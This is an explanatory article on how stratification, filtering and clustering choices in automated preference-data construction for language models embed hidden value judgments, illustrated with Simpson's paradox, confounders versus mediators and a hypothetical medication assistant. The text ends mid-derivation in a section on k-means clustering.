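# How grouping choices in automated preference data encode value judgments

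## How preference data is built automatically

Preference data is a set of records, each marking one response to a prompt as better than another. A prompt is the text a person gives to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large corpus, and then to imitate example answers. Finally, they use preference data to steer it towards the answers that people, or a stand-in for people, would prefer.

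The basic record is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Each pair records a judgment that somebody made under instructions, perhaps in a hurry, and a second reasonable person might have made the opposite one. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, such a record is not ground truth in the way that the answer to a sum is.

Automated preference construction produces preference pairs or rankings by a procedure, without a person judging every comparison. Early datasets relied on human labour throughout. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how later ones replaced it. In UltraFeedback, for instance, a pool of language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 scored them. People still choose the prompts, write the judging model's instructions and set the thresholds.

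People who build preference data automatically decide which responses to compare with each other. They usually group cases that seem alike and rank the responses within each group. Statisticians call such a group a stratum (plural strata), and they call a comparison across all cases at once a pooled comparison. The grouping determines which responses can rank highest, and so what the model learns to prefer.

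### The steps of one pipeline

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, document a complete pipeline for a family of Japanese language models. It ran as follows.

1. The team collected prompts, mostly by random sampling from the instruction data of the previous training stage, and added a set about safety.
2. The model in training produced four responses to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling for the four to differ.
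3. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, scored each response. For most prompts it gave a whole number from 1 to 10, taking in usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Safety prompts had their own scale from 1 to 5.
4. The four responses to a prompt formed a stratum. None of them competed with a response to a different prompt.
5. Within the stratum, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.
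6. Filters then removed some pairs. A helpfulness pair survived only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety pairs the limits were 3 and 1. The team also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.
7. The remaining pairs, 154,561 for the smaller of two models and 144,131 for the larger, went into training.

Suppose a prompt's four responses score 9, 7, 6 and 4. The pipeline outputs one pair, with the 9 preferred over the 4, and discards the two middle responses. If the scores are 6, 3, 3 and 2, it outputs no pair.

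Automated pipelines commonly pair the best response to a prompt with the worst. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) also does this, and cites earlier work in which five responses per prompt were enough for significant gains.

The scores can also come from a reward model, which the next part explains, or from users' behaviour instead of a judge model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "love" reactions that users of Meta's assistant gave to its answers. It also reports how such signals relate to retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of thumbs-up feedback was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But retention is a business measure, so a person who got the right answer on the first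 day and had no reason to return counts as a loss.

Production systems often group prompts before anyone scores a response. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and then thinned out clusters of near-duplicates. Stratified sampling adjusted the mix of remaining prompts by language, user purpose and conversation length. At least 10% of the samples had to be first turns, and no character could account for more than 3% of the conversations. Human annotators still provided the main preference signal, because the team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering.

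How much do such settings matter? He and colleagues tested them one at a time. They split a preference dataset into annotations (how responses get their scores), instructions (which prompts go in) and response pairs (which two responses meet), varied one part while holding the others fixed, and trained the same model each time. Their main results, on averages over standard benchmarks scaled to 100 points, were these:

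- A judge that scored each response alone, with minimal instructions, led to an average of 43.45. A judge that compared two responses side by side led to 41.47, and one that did so with detailed guidelines and explanations to 40.33.
- Prompts on which different models' responses had similar scores made better training material than prompts on which the scores varied widely.
- Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points (on a scale of 0 to 9) beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points, and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42.
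- Pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.

All the preferred settings together added 5.3 points over ordinary preference data, with only 14,000 pairs. So how the data is assembled has large effects even when the training method stays the same. But the results are averaged over tasks and not broken down by kind of user, so this design would not detect whether a setting that raised the average could also leave some people worse off.

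### From pairs to scores

Most methods that learn from preference pairs rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It assumes that every response has a score, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt x with responses A and B, and with r for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

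This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a score. It is trained on recorded preferences, without being given correct scores. Training adjusts the network to make those preferences likely under the formula, and the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded preference. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new responses without a person, so it can take the judge's place in a pipeline.

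*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, uses the language model itself to compute the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a reference copy, multiplied by a constant. Training on pairs raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. Liu and colleagues used DPO for the last step of their pipeline.

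*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula when people do the judging. Each response has one fixed true score, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a single logistic distribution for every prompt. The formula therefore treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared truth. If 50 of 100 annotators firmly want a short answer and the other 50 firmly want a long one, the two answers get equal fitted scores, as they would if all 100 had tossed a coin.

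### Why every prompt is already a stratum

Developers make a grouping choice even if they never think about grouping. If two responses to one prompt score 8 and 6, and two responses to another score 3 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better response an 88% chance of being preferred in both cases. Adding five points to both scores for the second prompt doesn't change that probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Rafailov and colleagues state the general rule that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes no preference probability. Pairs drawn from within prompts thus carry no information about whether the model serves the first prompt better than the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

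There is a good argument that the loss is harmless when each stratum contains a single prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the added amount doesn't change the best policy, or rule for choosing responses, under the usual training objective. The policy only determines how to answer a given question, so the difficulty of other people's questions doesn't matter. The argument is weaker when a stratum contains several different questions.

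Sun and colleagues find no reason in the Bradley–Terry model to compare only responses to the same prompt. They see an advantage in comparing across prompts, because those responses tend to differ more in quality and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In a worked example with normally distributed scores, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly, and about 72.5% when the variance of the scores doubles. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts responses to both identical and related prompts, and weights the contrasts. Comparing across prompts does yield cleaner labels, but part of the larger difference in quality comes from the prompts rather than the responses. Dataset builders choose how broadly to group prompts, and a single prompt is the narrowest grouping.

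The same structure appears in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) calls it and its variants a standard component of training pipelines. GRPO uses no pairs. The model produces a group of responses to one prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and a program, a judge model or a reward model gives each a reward. Each response then gets an "advantage":

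advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are four invented rewards for one prompt, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3:

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −5 | −1.67 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
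| C | 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 1.00 |

On a second prompt, the model does badly, and its four responses get rewards of 2.5, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.3. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the four advantages are the same as before. A response with a reward of 3.3 is reinforced as strongly as one with a reward of 9, because subtracting the mean removes the overall level of the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps between them. If all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting every advantage to zero in this case, so the model learns nothing from the prompt, whether the responses were all excellent or all useless.

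Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three well-known versions of the method and finds that their objectives differ in how they handle the standard deviation, not in the baseline they subtract. Some methods also normalise rewards over groups that span more than one prompt, where subtracting the group's average reward matters more.

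### Situations, responses and people

The word "group" can refer to three different things in this work, and confusing them causes trouble.

Situations are the circumstances in which someone needs a response: the prompt, the conversation so far, and the difficulty of the task. Developers group them to make comparisons fair. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models. If it sends the hard questions to the largest model, the raw logs can make that model look worse than it is. Comparing models within levels of difficulty guards against this error. In its extreme form, the error reverses the models' ranking, which is called Simpson's paradox.

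Responses can also be grouped by length, style or the model that wrote them. The length filter of Liu and colleagues, for example, compares each response only with others of similar length.

A user group is a set of people who share a characteristic or a need, whether or not the pipeline records it. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, uses the example of an assistant for peer reviewers. It proposes sorting the reviewers by seniority, type of institution and language background, with a minimum sample from each group. It also explains why behaviour alone is a poor guide to what people need. If one reviewer writes 800 words and another writes 400, the first may be a professor with a light teaching load and the second an equally expert postdoc writing at midnight. A system that treats length as a sign of quality will learn mostly from the professor.

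Grouping prompts by situation can unintentionally group the users who write them. Most questions about insulin come from people with diabetes and the people who look after them, so a cluster of these questions is close to a user group.

### An assistant for medication questions

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines in one of two styles. A brief answer gives the dose and the main warning in about 60 words. A detailed answer takes about 240 words and adds interactions, side effects and what to do about a missed dose. The company wants preference data that will teach the assistant which style to use.

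The assistant's logs contain the question, the style of the answer, a judge model's score from 1 to 10, and the user's rating of helpful or unhelpful if they left one. The logs don't include how many medicines the user takes, how easily they read, or whether they are asking for someone else. The assistant also gave detailed answers more often to complicated questions, so its choice of style was not random.

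Two people ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. One is healthy and takes no other medicine. The other mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner that makes ibuprofen dangerous. A pipeline that groups questions by risk separates these two, but one that groups them by medicine puts them together and looks for the answer style that does better across the whole group.

### Hidden value judgments

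A hidden value judgment is a choice about whose needs count, or which differences between cases are excused, that someone makes as a technical setting without recording it as a choice. *Whose?* argues more broadly that every technical choice in preference learning is a value choice about whose preferences matter. Taken literally, that is too broad to be much help, because it would include the number of examples a computer processes at once.

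Meta's 3% limit on each character meets only the first half of the test. It reduces the influence of people who chat with the most popular characters, but Nie and colleagues list the limit and explain that it is meant to keep those characters from dominating, so readers who disagree can see what to dispute.

The minimum score in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline is closer to the hidden kind. Liu and colleagues publish the number, but only as a rule for selecting pairs. This rule drops any helpfulness prompt on which the model's best response scored 6 or lower, so the questions the model handles worst contribute nothing to this stage of training. The results of He and colleagues suggest that the rule may well be right on average, since pairs with low scores made poor training material, but it still disadvantages people who ask those questions.

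The length filter also has a sound purpose, which is to stop the model from learning that longer answers are better. It removes pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The medication assistant's detailed answers are typically four times as long as its brief ones, so the filter removes nearly every pair that compares the two styles. The remaining pairs compare brief answers with brief ones and detailed answers with detailed ones. The company can't use them to determine whether a frightened person at two in the morning needed 60 words or 240.

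## Choosing what to hold constant when responses are compared

The length filter would leave the medication company with almost no pairs that compare brief and detailed answers, but the company still has its logs. Suppose it takes 500 rated answers in each style and counts the helpful ratings for each. It could compare all the detailed answers with all the brief ones, or it could hold the type of question constant by comparing only answers to similar questions. The choice of what to hold constant can determine which style appears more helpful.

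### Simpson's paradox in the medication logs

The company sorts the questions into routine ones, such as the usual dose of a painkiller, and complicated ones, such as how to combine it with four other medicines. It gets these invented results:

| Questions | Detailed answers: users satisfied | Brief answers: users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Complicated | 240 of 400 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
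| All | 330 of 500 (66%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |

Detailed answers did better on both routine and complicated questions but 12 percentage points worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The company would teach the assistant to be brief if it built its preference data from the bottom row, and to give detail if it used the two rows above.

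Under the strict two-group definition in *Simpson's Paradox* (Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay, 2021), one option must have the higher rate in both groups but not in the combined table. Many results that researchers call Simpson's paradox don't meet this definition, usually because a different option has the higher rate in each group. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, cite an estimate that full reversals make up about 2% of all possible tables of this size.

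A well-known medical case follows the same pattern as the medication logs. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) describes a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive procedure on small stones (93% to 87%) and on large stones (73% to 69%), but less often overall (78% to 83%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had tended to choose it for large stones, which are harder to treat.

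### Giving both styles the same mix of questions

The reversal is a matter of weights. A style's overall rate is the average of its rates in the two strata, weighted by the share of its answers that fell in each:

Detailed: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Brief: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%

The assistant gave 80% of its detailed answers to complicated questions and 80% of its brief answers to routine ones. Complicated questions left more users dissatisfied, whatever the style of the answer. The pooled comparison is therefore mostly between detailed answers to complicated questions, which satisfied 60% of users, and brief answers to routine questions, which satisfied 85%.

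Standardisation removes this difference by applying one mix of questions to both styles. The logs contain 500 routine and 500 complicated questions, so equal weights are a natural choice:

Detailed: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

Brief: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 50% = 67.5%

Detailed answers now lead by 7.5 points instead of trailing by 12, so the unequal mix accounted for 19.5 points. The same calculation for the kidney patients gives surgery a success rate of about 83% and the other procedure 78%.

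In this example, detailed answers would win under any mix of questions, as long as the company used the same mix for both styles. Their lead would be 5 points if every question were routine, 10 points if every question were complicated, and somewhere in between for any other mix. Yuan and colleagues connect this to the sure-thing principle: a method that helps in every case also helps on average, provided that the methods being compared face the same mix of cases. If the better style differs between strata, the principle doesn't apply, and the choice of mix can determine which style wins.

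Question difficulty is a confounder here, meaning a factor that affects both which response a user gets and how well the user receives it. Complicated questions made the assistant more likely to give detail and users harder to satisfy. Comparing answers within levels of difficulty keeps the effect of difficulty on satisfaction from being mistaken for an effect of style.

### The same numbers with a different cause

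The same numbers could also come from a different situation, in which the company assigned the two styles by tossing a coin and the strata are short and long conversations instead of routine and complicated questions. Detailed answers mention side effects and interactions, which users often ask about, so 400 of the 500 detailed answers led to long conversations, compared with only 100 of the 500 brief answers.

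This time the bottom row gives the right comparison. Assigning styles by coin flip gave both the same kinds of users and questions, so the 12-point difference is the effect of style, apart from chance. A new user has a 78% chance of being satisfied after a brief answer and a 66% chance after a detailed one.

Standardising would again produce 75% and 67.5%, and would again favour detailed answers, but the figures would now describe an impossible situation in which everyone gets a detailed answer and half the conversations still stay short. Only a fifth of conversations would stay short if everyone got a detailed answer. Detailed answers move many users from short conversations, which mostly go well, to longer ones, which often don't, and comparing answers within each kind of conversation leaves out that harm.

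Comparisons within a row have another problem, because the coin flip balanced the users overall but not those who ended up in short conversations. Users who had a short conversation after a detailed answer are the minority who found nothing in it to ask about, while those who had one after a brief answer are a much broader group.

Conversation length is a mediator in this version, meaning that the response changes it and affects the outcome through it. Researchers have mistakenly controlled for a mediator with real data. A University of Geneva text describes the birth-weight paradox, in which mothers' smoking seemed to reduce infant mortality once researchers controlled for the baby's weight, which is a mediator because smoking lowers it. The usual explanation is that a light baby whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to be light for some other reason, such as a birth defect, that is more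 dangerous than smoking.

The rule for someone choosing which response to give is to stratify on confounders and leave mediators alone.

### Why the table can't settle which is which

The two versions of the medication example have identical tables but opposite answers, so no calculation on the table could show which answer is right. Collecting more logs wouldn't help either. Frauen and colleagues explain that when the assumptions needed to recover an effect don't hold, more data only makes the biased estimate more precise. Pearl (2013) writes in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that teachers once used the paradox to show why people need training in statistics, and now also use it to show why statistics without causal knowledge isn't enough.

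The missing knowledge has to come from how the data was produced, and the order of events is a good place to start. A factor that was fixed before the response can't be a mediator. In this respect, it is safe to hold constant the length of a conversation up to the user's question, but not its length afterwards. Engineers may also know the rule the assistant used to pick a style, or they can have it pick at random for some users.

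Automated labels make it harder to hold the type of question constant. Suppose the company asks a language model to mark each logged question as routine or complicated, and shows it the whole exchange. A long answer full of warnings may lead the model to mark the question as complicated. The label then partly reflects the response, although everyone in the company thinks of it as a property of the question. The company can avoid this by hiding the answers when the model labels the questions.

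Even when the causes are known, whether to act on the combined or the separate figures can depend on the question being asked. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay make this point against Pearl with examples. The company's coin-toss data gives the overall effect of sending a detailed answer. A designer might instead want to know how users would feel about the extra detail if it didn't prolong the conversation. That is the direct effect, and estimating it does involve holding constant conversation length and anything else that affects both length and satisfaction.

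The best-known model ranking shows how much can depend on this. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In August 2024 its team began to publish a version of the ranking that holds style constant. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. They add to the Bradley–Terry model the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The length difference is a proportion:

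(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length between two answers, divided by their combined length, is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 words and 0.6 for the medication assistant's answers of 240 and 60 words. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the strongest effect of any style feature.

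Li and colleagues call length a confounder, though they concede that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". But length looks more like a mediator, because the model determines how long its answer is, and that length then influences the vote. They also acknowledge that length can accompany quality, for example when a model writes out its reasoning step by step and gets more answers right as a result. In such cases, holding length constant removes some of the credit for reasoning.

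So the adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if all the answers were equally long and similarly formatted. Developers who can easily change a model's style have good reason to want that estimate, but users get the model's answers at their actual length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking, which also controls for loading time, even though users of a slow model have to wait for its answers. By adjusting for these things, the makers of a ranking decide that some of what users like or dislike shouldn't count.

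### Berkeley admissions and legitimate explanations

The most famous dispute over what to hold constant is about people. For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, received 8,442 applications from men for graduate study and admitted 44% of them. It received 4,321 from women and admitted 35%, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the figures department by department in *Science* in 1975. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* reproduces the data for the six largest departments from a statistics textbook:

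| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four departments and men in two, so this isn't a full reversal by the strict definition, but the cause is the same as in the medication logs. About half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, those of all applicants combined, and each department had kept its admission rates for each sex, 39% of the men and 43% of the women would have got in. Across the whole university, Bickel and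 colleagues found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women after allowing for department.

Department is a mediator here, not a confounder, because an applicant's sex comes before the choice of department and may influence it. Someone who applied the rule from the medication example would not adjust for department and would report 45% against 30%. Those figures are correct if the question is whether women who apply to Berkeley get in as often as men. But most readers want to know whether the people who made the decisions treated men and women differently, and that requires comparing applicants within departments.

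Fairness researchers call a variable like department a legitimate explanatory variable if they accept it as a justification for a difference between groups. They then hold the decision-maker responsible only for the part of the difference that the variable doesn't explain. A causal diagram can show that sex affects admission through department, but not whether that effect is acceptable.

Department is a reasonable explanation in some respects, since applicants choose their department, each department makes its own decisions, and a department that rejects 94% of men can hardly be rejecting 93% of women because they are women. But schools may have steered girls away from the subjects that later had the most room, and a university has some say over how many places each subject gets. People who accept department as an explanation have decided that the admissions figures shouldn't measure these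 influences.

A company that builds preference data makes the same kind of decision, usually with less discussion. Suppose that 85% of fluent writers who use the medication assistant are satisfied with their answers, but only 55% of hesitant writers are. Fluency precedes the answer and influences it by affecting how clear the question is. It may also affect how users rate the answer. It therefore qualifies as a confounder, and the company should hold it constant when comparing brief answers with detailed ones.

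Once it does, however, the 30-point gap no longer appears in the comparison. Answers to hesitant writers are compared only with each other, so the best of them count as good. That would be fair if the gap existed only because unclear questions are harder to answer. But if the model serves these users badly because it learned mostly from fluent text, the company is excusing a fault it could fix. Causal analysis might show how much of the gap comes from each source, but it can't determine how well the assistant should handle an unclear question.

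Grouping by expertise raises the same problem. If the company groups users by medical knowledge, it can discover that laypeople want plainer answers than doctors do, but it can also use those groups to treat worse answers for laypeople as normal for them. Health regulators have a similar debate about whether to adjust hospitals' results for patients' poverty, as do fairness researchers about whether to require equal results within each group or overall.

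### When users' aims shape both prompts and feedback

Many pipelines compare only responses to the same prompt, which avoids the problem in the medication logs. But differences among the people who write the prompts can still confound the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a medical example. Experts tend to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers because of their work, while laypeople ask about other things. A reward model trained on everyone's votes may learn that jargon is good because most of the votes on jargon-filled answers came from experts, who like it.

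They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, to test how much damage this can do. In one part, people made ordinary requests and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses, and the less harmful response counts as preferred. Ordinary requests are therefore always paired with judgments of helpfulness, and attempts to provoke harm with judgments of harmlessness. Other researchers had already added artificial labels for each pair of responses based on the opposite aim, which made it possible to separate the type of prompt from the aim of the judgment.

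Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with equal numbers for each aim. In the first set, the prompt type matched the judge's aim half the time, so there was no confounding. They raised the share of matches in steps until it reached 100%, as in the original data. On each set they trained three kinds of reward model, all of which received the judge's aim as an input:

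- The base model took the aim as one more input alongside the text.
- The multihead model first condensed the text into a shared list of numbers, and then scored it with a separate component for each aim.
- The adversarial model added a penalty if the shared list made it possible to guess the judge's aim. This was meant to stop the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut.

They then measured how often each model predicted the preferred response on new comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

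| Matches in training | New comparisons | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Matched | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 50% | Mismatched | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | Matched | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 90% | Mismatched | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | Matched | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | Mismatched | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With complete confounding, all three models were little better than guessing on mismatched comparisons. A developer who tested them only on new examples from the original data would have seen the matched figures and might have concluded that the confounded training sets were the best. Including just 10% mismatched examples in the training data raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons by 5.4 points. Without any mismatched examples, the more elaborate models did slightly worse than the base model.

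Causal researchers use the term "overlap" for the requirement that every kind of user have some chance of encountering every kind of prompt and response. The medication logs had overlap because the assistant gave 100 brief answers to complicated questions. If it had answered every complicated question in detail, that cell of the table would read 0 of 0, and the company would have no brief answers to compare with the detailed ones in that stratum.

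The features of responses also need to vary independently. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the preferred response by a fixed combination of the truthfulness and instruction-following scores in the UltraFeedback dataset. They tested the reward model on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Its accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% when the two scores were uncorrelated in the training data, and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so this problem can arise in ordinary preference data.

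The reward models in the main case study had the advantage of receiving each judge's aim, which real logs seldom record. The study also covered only two aims and one dataset, with partly artificial labels, so the size of the effect may differ in other data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changes to data collection, such as assigning prompts to judges at random, asking people to explain their choices, and generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. Random assignment would break the link between aims and prompts, but people with different aims would still disagree about which response is better.

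### Reversals in real data

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, provide the clearest measured cases. Developers often test a new recommender on ratings that users gave while an older one was choosing what to show them. Jadidinejad and colleagues compared 104 recommenders this way using nDCG, a score that rises towards 1 as a system ranks the items a user liked closer to the top. They split the ratings into two strata, one for the few most popular items and one for everything else.

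On the MovieLens film ratings, the BPR method beat the WMF method in the ordinary test, by 0.373 to 0.369. On the 99% of ratings that were for less popular films, WMF won by 0.350 to 0.339. BPR won overall because of four films, on which it led by 0.695 to 0.418. Weighting the two groups of films by their numbers of ratings put WMF ahead, by 0.351 to 0.344.

This is a partial reversal, because the overall winner also won one of the strata. Both methods ran on the same ratings, whereas the two styles in the medication logs had different mixes. The ordinary test gave four films more influence than their 1% of the ratings would suggest. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on whether a recommender should be judged on the films that most people watch.

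A dataset of music ratings from Yahoo! provides independent evidence because some users also rated songs picked at random, which removes the old recommender's influence. BPR won the ordinary test there too, by 0.270 to 0.266, but another method, MF, won both the stratified test (0.256 to 0.249) and the random one (0.172 to 0.169). Across all 104 recommenders, the stratified test's ranking correlated at 0.71 with the random test's ranking, against 0.62 for the ordinary test. On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, stratifying also helped, but the correlation was still only 0.28, against 0.20 for the ordinary test.

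No published study appears to have measured a full Simpson's reversal in preference data for language models. Several have found something close to one:

- Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. These rankings differ between categories, which is not the same as every category contradicting the total.
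- *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 7 of 15 pairs of models swapped places between languages when language models did the judging. GPT-4o led GPT-5.4 by 35.6 points in English and trailed it by 11.3 in Spanish. On those two languages alone, GPT-4o would come out ahead whenever English made up more than about 24% of the test.
- *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased in one respect makes it more biased in others. The combined results showed no such effect, but ambiguous questions showed significant harm concerning physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, although harm in only some contexts falls short of the strict definition.

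Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, came closest to a direct check. They had language-model judges choose among three answers, two of them from closely related models. Across all prompts, adding a near-copy of a model took votes mainly from the model it resembled. Within individual prompts, the effect was smaller and clear for only two of the four judges, but it didn't reverse. In 1.8 million Arena votes, they also found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Adjusting the votes to a common mix of prompts left that figure at 1.37.

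Yuan and colleagues measured a related problem in training, which they call Simpson's bias. It arises when a developer averages a score over small batches but wants the score on all the data at once. If a model gets 1 of 1 right in one batch and 50 of 100 in another, the average of the two rates is 75%, but the overall rate is about 50%. When they trained a model to recognise paraphrases, the batch average and the overall score moved in opposite directions in 59 of 115 steps. For translation, this happened at 77 of 195 sampled points, although both scores rose over the whole training run. The same discrepancy can arise when a pipeline averages results over strata of different sizes, even if there is no confounder.

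The lack of a full reversal in Arena data is weak evidence about other preference data. According to Bakshi and colleagues, Arena pairs models using only past votes, not the difficulty of the current prompt, so competing models should face broadly similar questions. A reversal requires models to face very different mixes of questions, which is more likely in the private logs of companies that send hard questions to one model and easy ones to another.

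## Setting the number of groups, and what happens to rare needs

The medication example had two strata, routine questions and complicated ones, and a person could define both in a sentence. A company with 100,000 unlabelled questions usually forms its strata with clustering software, which sorts similar texts into groups called clusters. Someone still has to decide what counts as similar and how many clusters to make. Those choices largely determine whether a need that few users have gets its own stratum.

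### How software groups questions

Clustering starts with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model produces to represent the questions. The choice of model determines which differences between questions can affect the grouping. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) applied three embedding models to the same preference data, one for content, one for writing style and one for sentiment, and clustered each set of embeddings separately. A content model produces nearly identical embeddings for a polite question and a rude one about the same drug. A style model may separate them and place the polite one near a polite question about something else.

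Requests with nearly the same wording can also reflect very different needs. The question about taking ibuprofen for a headache changes by only a few words when the user adds that they take warfarin. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, give the example of a researcher who wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with one colleague and to embrace computational methods when working with another. The researcher's two requests for help might differ only in the colleague's name.

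The company next chooses how to measure distance. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, while Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them. If the company adds recorded facts such as age, it also has to choose their scale. Under Euclidean distance, a gap in age counts 12 times as much when age is recorded in months instead of years.

The most common clustering rule is k-means, where k is the number of clusters the developer asks for. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, describes the standard procedure:

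1. Place k centres among the questions.
2. Assign each question to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its questions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

K-means minimises the average squared distance between each question and the centre of its cluster. It assigns every question to a cluster, however badly the question fits. DBSCAN, another common method, forms clusters where points are dense and marks isolated points as noise, so a pipeline that discards the noise loses the most unusual questions.

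The last choice is k, the number of clusters. One cluster gives the pooled comparison, and a cluster for every prompt gives the grouping in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline. Between these extremes, k is the number of kinds of question the company is willing to distinguish. Developers often try several values and compare a score, averaged over all questions, for how tight and well separated the clusters are. A group with 2% of the questions therefore has 2% of the influence on that average.

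### Why k-means absorbs small groups

Suppose the company asks for two clusters of painkiller questions. Of these questions, 2% mention kidney disease, which makes ibuprofen and similar drugs risky. The other 98% differ only in wordiness. In the embedding, these 98% are spread evenly along a line of length L. The kidney disease questions are all at one point off to the side, at a distance d from the middle of the line.

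Giving a minority with share p its own cluster reduces the error by:

p(1 − p)d²

Splitting the majority into a terse half and a wordy half reduces it by about:

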